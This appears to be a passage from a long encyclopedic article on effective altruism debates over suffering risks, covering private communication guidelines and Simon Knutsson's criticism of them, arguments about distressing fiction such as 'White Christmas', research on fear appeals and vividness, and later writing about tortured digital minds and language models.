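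Many of the most influential people and groups in effective altruism endorsed Beckstead's document. The organisations were the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. The individuals were Bostrom, Shulman and the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord. Like EAF, Beckstead told authors to put the truth first if it conflicted with cooperation. He didn't want them to treat any idea as more plausible than they thought it was.

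### From private documents to public ones

Both documents were private at first. Beckstead last updated his on 3 July 2019 and didn't intend to publish it. It was shared with staff at the endorsing organisations and a few other authors. EAF sent its own guidelines to the most active suffering-focused authors and asked recipients to check with Torges before passing them on.

On 18 July, Torges sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked at FRI. Knutsson (2019) criticised them in an essay first published on 16 October and revised several times. The essay quotes long passages from EAF's version of 10 September. Knutsson no longer had access to the July version and suspected that EAF had softened the wording after he complained.

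The Effective Altruism Foundation decided to make the guidelines public that December. In its plans for 2020, it explained that some community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed. It listed its handling of the guidelines among the year's mistakes, saying it had not sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the full text sooner. Vollmer announced the links a little later in a comment under the post.

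### Knutsson's allegations

Knutsson mainly alleges that EAF and Beckstead coordinated privately to influence which ideas about ethics people write about in public, at a time when a lot of money was changing hands. Some of what follows comes from private conversations, for which he is the only source.

Knutsson alleges that someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made its grant if EAF hadn't written the guidelines. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant, and EAF's suggested reading included his dissertation and work by several of his colleagues. Knutsson asked whether the money was meant partly to silence pessimistic views. He said he didn't ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI.

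Knutsson also describes attempts to influence particular texts. A journal had accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which argues that a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism also applies to rival theories. A theory that ranks futures by their total well-being, for example, could also approve of killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Knutsson says that Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and didn't pursue the matter after Knutsson refused. He also says that Vollmer told him about a forum post that quoted the paper, and that Vollmer might have discouraged the post if it had used the phrase "world destruction".

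The same argument made Knutsson doubt the official reason for the guidelines. Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord had done a lot to promote traditional utilitarianism and similar views, which could also seem to justify killing, so Knutsson found it hard to believe that they were worried only about talk of ethics leading to violence. He suspected that they were more worried about killing that would prevent a vast, happy future, and that Beckstead may have wanted his own priorities to spread.

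Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and reports that a spokesman had nothing to add to the web page about the grant. He also asked Torges similar questions. According to his summary of the replies, Torges couldn't share further information, and EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

Open Philanthropy wrote on the web page that EAF's work was speculative and suffering-focused, and so could be counterproductive if people didn't communicate about it carefully. For this reason Open Philanthropy had felt ambivalent about EAF. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

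The funder openly wanted a change of emphasis, and it gave a grant to an organisation that was making one. This fits Knutsson's claim that the guidelines and the grant were connected, but it doesn't show that the grant was conditional on the guidelines or that anyone used it to buy silence.

Most reactions on the EA Forum were unfavourable. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford wrote that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world seemed very reasonable. He called it bad practice to publish accusations without trying to verify them or giving the accused a chance to reply. Another commenter thought Knutsson was naive, because organisations set ethical standards for sharing their research. One person defended the essay, but mostly on matters unrelated to the guidelines. Somebody else thought a better-researched piece a third as long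 could have been valuable.

Knutsson agreed that it would have been fair to ask people for comment first. He said he lacked the time, couldn't have taken the answers at face value, and was concerned for his own safety.

Hurford's point is a good defence of a rule against encouraging mass murder, but Knutsson was objecting to a broader request. EAF asked authors to say less, including in scholarly publications, about whether the future will be bad overall. A philosopher who complied might leave out a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its truth.

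### Whether the two sides gave up as much

A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 first saw the arrangement as a one-sided concession in return for grants. After learning more about Beckstead's guidelines, the commenter still thought the trade was uneven. In the commenter's view, other longtermists only had to mention flawed futures and s-risks, which they should care about anyway, while suffering-focused authors had to cite arguments against their own values and tone down their arguments against other people's values.

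Vollmer replied under the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) post that both sets of guidelines recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter most to the other side. He thought balanced writing would persuade more people in the effective altruism movement. He said EAF's recent workshops and early drafts had attracted far more engagement than its older suffering-focused material, though he was less sure that the same held outside the movement. He added that most feedback on the guidelines had been positive and that EAF would revise or drop them if they didn't work.

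The commenter partly changed their mind and accepted that the arrangement might be fair even though the duties differed. The texts partly support both of them. Beckstead did ask longtermists to flag their assumptions about value, which the commenter had overlooked. But an author can do that in half a sentence, while EAF wanted its authors to present some of the best arguments against their views.

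The trade looks better for EAF if judged by how many people read the results, as Torges argued in the July message that Knutsson quotes. He admitted that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, it had been able to give input on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, which Torges expected to be among the movement's most widely read texts on longtermism. A paragraph on s-risks in such a book might reach more people than an essay on FRI's website.

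That helps someone who mainly wants less suffering in the future but, as the commenter pointed out, is less useful to someone who wants to spread suffering-focused ethics. The commenter suggested having two organisations, one for s-risks and one for suffering-focused views, and had heard talk of a second. That may have been CRS, but the commenter didn't name it.

The commenter also asked whether the guidelines discouraged authors from arguing that other causes deserve more attention than extinction. Vollmer replied that such arguments seemed fine. He was more hesitant about advocating voluntary human extinction, which he thought might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing.

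### Was the fear out of proportion?

Dawn Drescher, who has argued that more people should work on s-risks, later called this kind of fear greatly exaggerated. She was answering the view that people should admit the importance of s-risks only in private, in case naive negative utilitarians decide to destroy the world. She compared this to never discussing gun violence in public for fear of encouraging people who want to overthrow the American constitution. Like Knutsson, she pointed out that a utilitarian who cares about happiness might want to replace humanity with happier beings, yet nobody avoids talking about happiness for that reason. Someone can also think an empty world would be better without wanting to bring it about. The suffering-focused people she knew cared deeply about cooperating with others.

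EAF's guidelines are milder than the view Drescher criticized, since they encourage public writing about ways to reduce s-risks. Her comparison with happiness is harder to answer. Beckstead asked longtermists to discourage extremism by mentioning moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone, but he didn't ask them to talk less about how wonderful the future could be.

A defender of the guidelines could say that one violent reader would be enough to do terrible harm, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth some inconvenience. That is a good reason to leave out a gruesome passage that the argument doesn't need, but a weaker reason to leave out a sincere estimate that the future will be bad, since the estimate may be the whole point of the text. The rule about images is therefore easier to defend than the request to play down pessimism, although Knutsson and the commenter on EAF's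 plans focused on that request and hardly discussed images.

### Expected and actual harm to credibility

EAF's insiders expected some kinds of writing to damage their reputation, but there is less evidence that any had. A comment under *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* on the EA Forum is the sort of attack they feared. It calls FRI a "pseudo-think tank" that promotes mass killing, and accuses CEA of promoting terrorism by endorsing FRI. But it came from one hostile reader, who was angry about extinction and didn't mention simulated hells or tortured copies.

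Open Philanthropy's ambivalence is more telling because it came from a major funder and concerned work that EAF had already done. The funder attributed it to the work as a whole being speculative and focused on suffering. Vivid scenarios may have contributed to that impression, but the grant page doesn't mention them, and EAF still got the money.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also reported that its work on s-risks had received less engagement than it could have, which it attributed to a lack of collaboration with people working on existential risk. After asking for feedback, EAF turned from public moral advocacy towards research and encouraged others to do the same. Outsiders' opinions led to this change, although EAF said it considered research more pressing anyway. The change concerned the promotion of moral views, and EAF didn't say that anyone had complained about its imagery.

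None of these documents includes a count of donors, recruits or collaborators lost because of a frightening description. EAF had planned to reassess its efforts to build ties with other longtermists at the end of 2020. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the group postponed its evaluation of the guidelines by a few months.

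## The debate over distressed readers and "AI hell"

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who teaches a class on effective altruism, wishes he had never seen "White Christmas". He wrote in an EA Forum comment that the episode is too distressing for most people and haunts their dreams for weeks. He considered virtual hells very important to think about, but suggested discussing them at a fairly abstract level, without trying to make anyone feel what they would be like.

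He was replying to *Binding Fuzzies and Utilons Together*, a post that had offered the episode as a good example. The title plays on an essay in which Yudkowsky advised people to keep the good deeds that make them feel good ("fuzzies") separate from those that do the most good ("utilons"). The post endorsed this advice for individuals but suggested that effective altruism as a whole might gain from combining the two. It compared the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which is mostly numbers, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation's, which opens with the story of one sick child. The child's story benefits from the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more readily to a particular person than to members of a statistical group.

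The post suggested using fiction for longtermist causes, since people in the far future can't supply testimonials. Its examples included the *Black Mirror* episodes "White Christmas" and "Black Museum". The writers expected emotional material to bring in more donations. They also expected, with less confidence, that it would attract more members and make staff work harder. Neither had a background in psychology, and they wanted experiments before any charity spent much money on the idea.

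Miller, who had worked in psychology for almost 40 years and done some consulting for advertisers, supported learning more about persuasion. But he objected that effective altruists deal with problems so large that a truly compelling portrayal could depress, paralyse or traumatise people. He had learned not to assign Tomasik's essay on wild-animal suffering to his students because it can induce serious depression, extreme anxiety and even panic attacks. He added that vegan activists had learned from bitter experience that some gore from factory farms helps persuade meat-eaters, but too much does not.

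EAF's guidelines warned in 2019 that graphic descriptions could lead readers to act rashly, but gave no example. Miller worried about the readers themselves, and he had seen some of them react. But he didn't say how many students the essay had upset, and the essay describes real animals, which students can't dismiss as fiction. His claim that most people can't handle "White Christmas" is probably too strong, since it is a television drama that people choose to watch. The claim is also mainly about the murder suspect's copy, who suffers for millennia, while Daniel's talk used Greta's months of isolation, which are easier to bear.

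A teacher has reason to be careful even if only a few students would be badly affected, because a class doesn't choose its reading. The same goes for a speaker whose audience came to hear about charity.

### A small dose

One of the post's writers replied that Miller had conflated grasping the number of victims with grasping how intensely one person suffers. Because of scope insensitivity, people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and the writer doubted that much could be done about this. But people can get a very good sense of how intense one person's suffering is, and this is what can hurt them. The writer agreed that giving people a full intuitive grasp of intense suffering would be a really bad idea, but thought a small dose might let them relate to it without being harmed. For this writer, the two *Black Mirror* episodes had been about the right amount.

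The distinction is a good one. "White Christmas" has only a few victims, so the scale of the suffering can't be what gave Miller nightmares. The small number of victims also limits what the episode can do for the cause. A shaken viewer has felt how severe such suffering could be, but severity is only one axis of Bostrom's grid. Adding a million more computers full of copies would make the future a million times worse but would hardly make the viewer sadder.

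Miller and the writer disagreed less than it first appears. Miller also wanted somewhat more emotional material for recruitment and fundraising, at a level between indifference and paralysing horror, and he thought experiments should find the right level. But anyone can open a public essay, and the level that was right for one of the two was far too much for the other.

Both also liked hopeful material. Miller recommended Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, and another commenter said the emotional appeal of Ord's *The Precipice*, with its trillions of lives to save, had played a huge part in drawing them to longtermism. *Emphasizing emotional altruism in effective altruism* argues more generally that awe, outrage and fear don't surface enough in the movement, given how important they are to some people.

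### Why so few people work on it

Dawn Drescher had a different problem. Most people in effective altruism and AI safety weren't upset by s-risks, because they paid them little attention. After the release of GPT-4 she asked both communities for explanations in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*

Drescher considered s-risks from AI more important, more neglected and more tractable than alignment. She would accept one second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 300 million to one. Tomasik's ratio is similar, since he would require thousands of years of happy life in return for a minute at the stake, and a thousand years contain about 500 million minutes. Drescher put the chance of an s-risk at between 0.1 and 10 per cent, with the same minimum as Baumann, and guessed that a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on alignment. She explained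 the work's tractability by comparing it to a shooting range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target.

She posted some possible explanations as separate answers, so that people could vote on them, and argued against several. The discussion is a useful list of reasons but a poor guide to how common each one is, because people who find the subject unbearable are the least likely to join a discussion with "hell" in its title.

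Some people may find suffering too draining to think about. Drescher replied that the work is mostly writing game theory simulations and papers, which makes it easy to block out thoughts of suffering. She also mentioned the possibility that the rich technology founders who pay for much of the research like exciting moonshots and would lose interest if they kept hearing about averting suffering. On LessWrong, one reader said that fear kept them away from the subject and guessed that a few alignment researchers might avoid it for similar reasons.

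Drescher's reply would reassure someone already considering a research job, but it doesn't help a person who stops reading at the first description of a simulated hell and never learns what the job involves.

Drescher distinguished three forms of the explanation that s-risks seem too unlikely. People might think that s-risks are very unlikely, or that they are perhaps a tenth as likely as extinction and so not a priority, or they might find it hard to work on something that probably won't happen. She disagreed with the first. The second didn't account for the stakes. She estimated that s-risk work was 10^12 times as valuable as other work on existential risk before taking probability into account, so a tenfold lower probability would still leave a factor of 10^11. She had no answer to the third.

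One commenter argued that astronomically good and astronomically bad futures are both tiny targets, but that powerful people are aiming only at the good ones. Another thought an AI was unlikely to produce much suffering on purpose or by accident, but expected human sadists to torture uploads for fun. Since they could run the victims very fast and in parallel, this might be many times worse than factory farming. Daniel had ranked the dangers the other way round, treating malice as a tiny part of the total. The second commenter's fear looks much more like "White Christmas" than Daniel's does, though the comment doesn't mention the episode.

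Drescher thought some people avoided the topic of s-risks because they wrongly assumed that only negative utilitarians could care about them. She also suggested that extinction feels more urgent because it would kill the people now reading about it, while the worst s-risks would probably happen to others, who might not be biological beings.

Another commenter pointed out that a person can know about the subject, believe in it and still have no practical way to help. A nurse who reads a book about AI would need a new degree and several years' savings, and even people with computer science degrees have a slim chance of a job at the few organisations doing such research. Drescher said she was in much the same position. She had tried several options, found that direct research gave her feedback too slowly to hold her attention, and settled on improving the funding of other people's work.

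This last explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to recruit people with frightening stories, because a story could convince the nurse completely and still only frighten her. A LessWrong user told Drescher that she would get further by asking readers to do something specific next week than by asking why they weren't obsessed with the topic.

### Selling it as trade

Drescher also suggested describing the work in a way that made suffering less prominent. Researchers could say they wanted to unlock positive-sum trades, deals that leave both sides better off, for the flourishing of our descendants. They could talk about distributing the gains from AI fairly, or about the institutions an AI economy would need to run on trust. She said they should follow this with a detailed explanation so as not to be dishonest, and admitted that this way of thinking would, if anything, make her less motivated.

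The description is accurate for research on conflict between AIs. Two parties who would both gain from a trade may fight because neither trusts the other to deliver. They can trade if a third party holds the goods in escrow until both have delivered. A reader asked Drescher whether she hoped to find an argument for human values that any AI would accept. She said she hoped only for a neutral instrument like escrow, which works whatever the parties want.

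A commenter wondered why anybody should work on this now, since intelligent AIs would surely find such instruments themselves. Drescher answered that there may be several incompatible ways to make a deal, each favouring a different side, and that clever people have often made disastrous decisions because they thought somebody was bluffing. Another participant agreed that AI conflict was a top priority but didn't accept her original argument. This person said that some rational AIs wouldn't avoid conflict by default, so developers should try to build ones that would.

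The cheerful version fits other s-risks badly, because suffering subroutines and animals on newly settled planets have nothing to trade. Supporters who joined because of the talk about trade might also be surprised to learn what the researchers were trying to prevent, which is presumably why Drescher wanted the full explanation to follow.

### A reader who found the essays too hard

A 16-year-old wrote in the same discussion that they had tried reading CLR, CRS, Tomasik, Baumann and Magnus Vinding, but found the essays too hard and theoretical. They found it really hard to imagine an AI suffering, and asked how likely it is that one could suffer as animals do. They also asked for persuasive arguments and for scenarios in which AI causes astronomical suffering without being sentient itself.

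Drescher explained that researchers have listed markers of sentience in invertebrates, some of which might apply to computers. She thought reinforcement learning was the most fundamental, because an agent has no reason to avoid some kinds of feedback unless they are undesirable to it. She also described a scenario in which an AI that feels nothing creates beings that do, such as emulated animal brains. She thought the most convincing arguments would come from talking to researchers in person.

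So abstract writing also loses readers. Greta's story would have helped this reader imagine a program that suffers, but not judge how likely that is. Miller's students and the 16-year-old needed opposite things from the same body of writing.

### A believable torturer

Miller, who warned that he had read little about s-risks, had a hunch that people who had read Banks's *Surface Detail* were likely to take s-risks seriously and that most others were not. He called the book harrowing and said it was the only fiction he had come across that gave AIs a lasting reason to make sentient beings suffer.

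In the novel, the dead are made to suffer because religious fundamentalists think they deserve it. Miller found it somewhat difficult to imagine why, without vengeful religions and powerful psychopaths, anybody would deliberately make others suffer on a wide scale. Even if somebody did, he thought, less psychopathic people might notice and rescue the victims, as they do in the novel.

Drescher hadn't read it, but said she could think of plenty of scenarios that were realistic by the standards of AI safety. They were modelled on what terrorists do when they fight powerful governments, and only the technology was missing. She didn't spell them out, but she probably had in mind the kind of extortion that CLR studies, which doesn't require the extortionist to believe that the victims deserve to suffer.

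Miller's doubt also applies only to deliberate torture, not to incidental s-risks. The novel seems to have made one cause of such suffering vivid to him and others harder to see, much as Tversky and Kahneman suggested a compelling scenario would. This problem with fiction is unrelated to distress. A reader who takes s-risks seriously because of Banks's fundamentalists could stop worrying once persuaded that such people will never control enough computers.

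Some readers marked their disagreement with Miller's comment, and he asked why. One person guessed that they doubted the novel had significantly influenced most people who take s-risks seriously. Miller replied that he hadn't meant his comment too literally.

### Experiments with frightening messages

For about seventy years, psychologists have studied the related question of whether fear appeals work. These messages try to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer unless they follow the advice given. Researchers still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks fear appeals change attitudes and behaviour, and another that thinks they usually trigger defensive reactions.

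The largest body of evidence favours the first camp. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

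The effect depended on what the message contained and what it asked for:

| Kind of message | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Says that people can take the recommended action, or that it works | 0.43 |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses that the harm is severe and that you are at risk | 0.39 |
| Stresses only that the harm is severe | 0.23 |

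A typical s-risk story has the weaker feature in each comparison. "White Christmas" doesn't tell its viewers what to do, a career in s-risk research takes years, and the victims would be somebody else's copies. The figures can't simply be combined, because they come from comparing different studies, but they suggest an effect nearer to 0.2 than 0.4.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings give some support to both sides of the argument about how frightening the messages should be. In the 21 samples that allowed a proper comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.34 to 0.24). If extra horror doesn't persuade, there is little reason to distress readers with it. But the very frightening messages didn't clearly do worse either, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. That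 counts against Miller's expectation that compelling portrayals would be counterproductive, at least for the messages that psychologists have tested. The studies measured persuasion and not how participants slept afterwards, so they don't address his concern for his students.

A common theory of fear appeals explains why "no path" and "too sad" might be connected. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises it as saying that people who feel threatened tend to deal with the danger if they believe they can do something about it, but if they feel helpless, they tend to deal with their fear instead by avoiding the message, playing it down or rejecting it. A reader who dismisses simulated hells as science fiction may be doing this or may just find them implausible, and an observer can't tell which. Frightening messages that offered no remedy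 still had a positive average effect of 0.21, contrary to the strongest form of the theory, which predicts that such messages make matters worse.

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, an EA Forum guide for people who work on existential risk, gives similar advice. It recommends finding out what an audience can do before trying to alarm it, and setting a specific goal, such as persuading people to choose certain careers, rather than a vague one, such as informing them about AI risk.

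Most of this evidence is about health. Only 43 of the samples used messages on other subjects, and the 13 about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. In most samples, researchers also measured the outcome on the same day, and people who intend to act may not follow through. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely than people who saw one without it to get a tetanus vaccine, which takes much less effort than changing careers.

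### Vividness without fear

A message can be vivid without being frightening, so vividness and fear need separate evidence. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The experimenters randomly assigned people to a vivid message or a dull one, for example a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or a personal story instead of statistics. Vivid messages had a stronger effect on attitudes (d = 0.31) and intentions (d = 0.39).

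These averages are probably somewhat too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported no significant effect without giving the figures needed for the calculation. Earlier reviewers had concluded that the effect was weak if it existed at all, and some experiments had found the opposite effect. In one, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, possibly because the details distracted them from the argument. Greta's story could easily distract listeners in the same way, since her treatment is so memorable that they might forget that a single victim isn't an s-risk.

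In two other experiments, people rated a message with vivid details as more persuasive than a dull version, but it didn't change their attitudes any more than the dull one did. A fan of s-risk writing who says that an episode or a comic would surely win people over may be making the same mistake.

### Harms that are far away

Climate change is a better comparison than vaccination, because it mostly harms other people and one person can do little about it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

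Arousing negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about the climate on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest effect in the study, but it didn't get more trees planted. Participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page. People who had gone through the negative material appeared to do fewer pages than the control group, possibly in part because the material took a long time to get through and left them with less patience for the task.

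Writing a letter to a member of a future generation also makes distant people easier to imagine, but doesn't rely on horror. It increased support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 per cent, though it also appeared to reduce tree planting.

If s-risk stories work in the same way, they will get people to talk about simulated hells more than to act. But most participants already believed in climate change, and the interventions had little effect on sceptics. Most people who hear about tortured copies for the first time are closer to the sceptics, since they have to accept that software can suffer before the story can worry them about the real future.

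In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI itself. They showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four short messages from a list of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score, and an emotional one-line story about an AI therapist also did badly. The researchers concluded that people respond to harms they can connect with their own lives.

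That is a problem for messages about s-risks, which are further from daily life than extinction is. The ranking is more convincing than one of the explanations for it. Trippenbach and colleagues relied partly on terror management theory, the theory that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, but Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of its predictions and found support for none of them. An s-risk story also doesn't have to remind anyone of death. The problem for the murder suspect's copy, for example, is that he can't die. The survey also measured how people compared messages, not how many of them signed anything.

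None of these experiments used a story about digital copies, but the writers who recommended "White Christmas" had described one that could. They wanted a charity to send an emotional video to a random half of its donors, then ask all of them how important the cause seemed and whether they meant to give again. Researchers could replace the video with Greta's story and give the other half a plain explanation of s-risks. To settle the disagreement with Miller, they would also have to ask people how they had slept and count how many stopped watching.

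## Appeals to a wider public, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 BBC Future, a website for long features, published an article by the journalist Di Minardi about a fate that could be "worse than extinction". Minardi's main example was a totalitarian government that uses AI to stay in power permanently and keeps most of the world in misery. The victims are ordinary people rather than digital copies.

This was a sensible choice for a general audience, because readers know roughly what a dictatorship is like and nobody doubts that its subjects can suffer. But a dictatorship on one planet is too small to be an s-risk, so writers who wanted to convey the cosmic scale needed less familiar victims, such as digital copies. Eight billion people suffering under a dictatorship for a thousand years would experience 8 trillion years of misery. A million computers full of suffering, sped-up copies would produce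 10^15 subjective years of misery in a single calendar year, which is 125 times as much.

### An animated introduction

The YouTube channel Rational Animations released the video "S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction" in May 2024. Allen Liu wrote most of the script and won a contest with it. Writer, a pseudonymous member of the channel's team, gave feedback, and some of the researchers the script cites also reviewed it. Liu and Writer posted the script on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

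The script explains Bostrom's grid and the comparison of possible futures to lottery tickets, but leaves out Greta. Its examples are galaxies whose dictators are constantly at war, factory farms on innumerable planets, and a sentient program that somebody accidentally puts in a state of terrible suffering and copies onto billions of computers. The program, which has no way to tell anyone, is much closer to what Daniel feared in 2017 than Greta, the talkative victim he used to illustrate that fear.

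Liu and Writer expected viewers to find these scenarios too much like science fiction. They replied that H. G. Wells had imagined a war with atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and that people now take nuclear war very seriously. Wells also imagined a Martian invasion, which hasn't happened. The atomic bomb example shows that a scenario from fiction can come true, but not how often that happens.

In their other reply, Liu and Writer compared s-risks to car accidents. The chance of dying in a car accident in the next year is about 1 in 10,000, and people still wear seatbelts because they are easy to use and they work. Baumann's minimum for the chance of an s-risk is ten times higher, so on his figures s-risks are clearly probable enough to warrant precautions. It is less clear that there are easy and effective ways to prevent them. Liu and Writer suggested getting people to care about more kinds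 of beings and keeping malevolent people out of power, but neither is as easy or as well tested as wearing a seatbelt.

The video post got 54 points and two comments on LessWrong, both mostly jokes. The discussion on the EA Forum was more serious. One viewer asked whether it followed that human extinction might be desirable as a way to avoid an s-risk. EAF had told authors in its guidelines to watch for this question, and Liu and Writer had tried to answer it in advance by pointing out that the alternative to astronomical suffering doesn't have to be extinction. One commenter replied that it definitely did follow if an s-risk was likely enough. Others replied that many ways of making extinction more likely would also make s-risks more likely, and that the same effort would do more good if it went directly into preventing s-risks.

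The script has no graphic passages, so horror can't have prompted the question. The claim that some futures are worse than extinction can be enough to make an attentive viewer ask it. EAF's rule about vivid descriptions would not have prevented that.

Another viewer wanted everyone to agree that factory farming was an s-risk that had already happened, to remove the "sci-fi" vibe. One commenter was sympathetic because factory farming had been unprecedented when it began. Another cited the definition from Daniel's talk and doubted that a century of factory farming had caused more suffering than hundreds of millions of years of life in the wild. A third very strongly disagreed because factory farming seemed like "absolutely nothing" next to digital minds trapped in hell.

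Even this small and friendly audience disagreed about the most familiar example. Some wanted to lead with the animals because people can see that they are real, while others thought the imaginary victims mattered far more.

### From copied brains to chatbots

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the imagined victim was usually a copied human, an animal or a subroutine. In April 2023 a forum user called rime worried, in *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, about a period when AIs would be advanced enough to be tortured but still too weak to resist humans. If such AIs were available worldwide, rime wrote, some people would enjoy torturing them anonymously, and because AIs process information very fast, a sadist could torture one to death any number of times.

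rime proposed several safeguards. Developers should never release the code of the AIs most likely to be "torturable", should not let anyone use them anonymously, and should train them to leave a conversation when they detect ill intent. One reader replied that the description had "evoked my empathy" and increased their concern for the AIs themselves. That is only one person, but it is direct testimony that an image of this kind changed somebody's mind, and rime needed only a few sentences and no plot.

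*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the EA Forum, develops the same fear. Its author expects AI to cause explosive economic growth, after which private citizens will own a great deal of computing power and be fairly free to run what they like on it. The author suspects that futurists have overlooked the problem because they expect either extinction or a utopia under a single authority, and thinks a messier, less centralised future is more likely. It is already easy to find people online who enjoy putting language-model characters through gory or stressful scenes. The author takes no position on whether this is wrong today, but thinks it will become wrong at some point as digital minds develop.

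When the author raised this in person, people answered that anyone can already torture an animal in secret. The author replied that an owner could design a digital mind to suffer more intensely than any animal can. The post ends with research questions, mostly about enforcement. Governments might have to monitor what people run on their own computers, which would threaten privacy and concentrate power. The author hopes that protection against engineered diseases will require similar monitoring, so that supporters of the two causes could work together.

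These crimes would be horrible, but it would take a lot of them to make an s-risk. Suppose that 100 million people own powerful enough computers, that one in 10,000 of them is a sadist, and that each sadist keeps 1,000 minds in torment all the time. That makes 10 million victims, or about one for every 800 people now alive. If the minds ran at a thousand times normal speed, they would experience 10 billion years of torment each calendar year, which is still far too little for an s-risk. The post itself compares these crimes to child pornography, which is terrible at any scale. The post got 6 points and no comments.

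The third piece is a story, "Simulated Qualia Mugging", by the user skunnavakkam. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, dates it to April 2026. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and "mugging" recalls Pascal's mugging. In the story, an Israeli company uploads Oren, the rebellious son of a billionaire named Eli. A copy of the upload leaks and ends up with the Chinese government, whose officials telephone Eli and demand a key that would expose Israeli intelligence.

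Eli refuses because hundreds of thousands of people would die, and a few hours of his son's suffering can't outweigh that. The officials then say they have trained a virtual environment to maximise Oren's negative emotions and are about to run it for trillions of simulated hours. Eli agrees to hand over the key, but a hidden safeguard saves him by erasing the upload while he is still typing.

The story neatly dramatises the kind of threat that CLR studies. Nobody in it enjoys the torture, the officials promise to stop once they are paid, and the threat works only because Eli loves his son. Its persuasive force comes from multiplying the suffering.

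The sum is less reliable than Eli realises. In the story, the newest AI supercomputer runs a thousand people at once. At normal speed, a thousand copies would take about 114,000 years to reach a combined one trillion hours. The officials would need either a huge speed-up or a huge number of machines.

Oren is an emulation of the old kind, but skunnavakkam's worry extends to language models, which "might have a decent claim" to moral status. Companies may look after the models they keep private, but thousands of others are free to download, and anyone could put one in an environment designed to make it suffer. skunnavakkam finds it entirely believable that doing so will be trivial by 2030. The post scored 15 points, again with no comments.

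### What the new victims can feel

Each of these writers places the suffering in the future, or at least leaves open whether today's models can suffer. skunnavakkam admits to wanting today's models not to be moral subjects, because that would remove the problem. Experts surveyed on digital minds gave a median chance of 20 per cent that any would exist by 2030, so the story's date is early but not absurd. Torturing such a mind would also have to be cheap and easy by then.

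The change from emulations to language models makes the images more topical but weakens the evidence of suffering. An emulation's scream would be a fairly good sign of pain, because the program would work like the original brain, which could feel. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about pain, and can write a convincing scream for any character on request. One LessWrong commenter thought it was bad to abuse anything that can show distress, conscious or not, but wondered what would be different if a human author had imagined the same dialogue, which most people wouldn't consider torture.

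Language models have an advantage in these appeals because they already exist, and a reader of rime's post has probably talked to a chatbot that week. Nobody has uploaded a human being, so a viewer of "White Christmas" has to accept a future technology before worrying about its victims.

*AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, also describes the fears of a writer named Rourke. Rourke worries that digital minds might have no privacy for their own thoughts and might be unable to die, and that people will value them less because they are artificial. Rourke also points out that people with unchecked power over others have often been unimaginably cruel. This is almost exactly Greta's situation, presented as a question about duties rather than as a story.

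### Fear of hell as a political tool

In his October 2025 LessWrong post *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, James Miller, an economist at Smith College (not the psychologist Geoffrey Miller), proposed using the images to frighten politicians. None of the writers discussed above proposed this.

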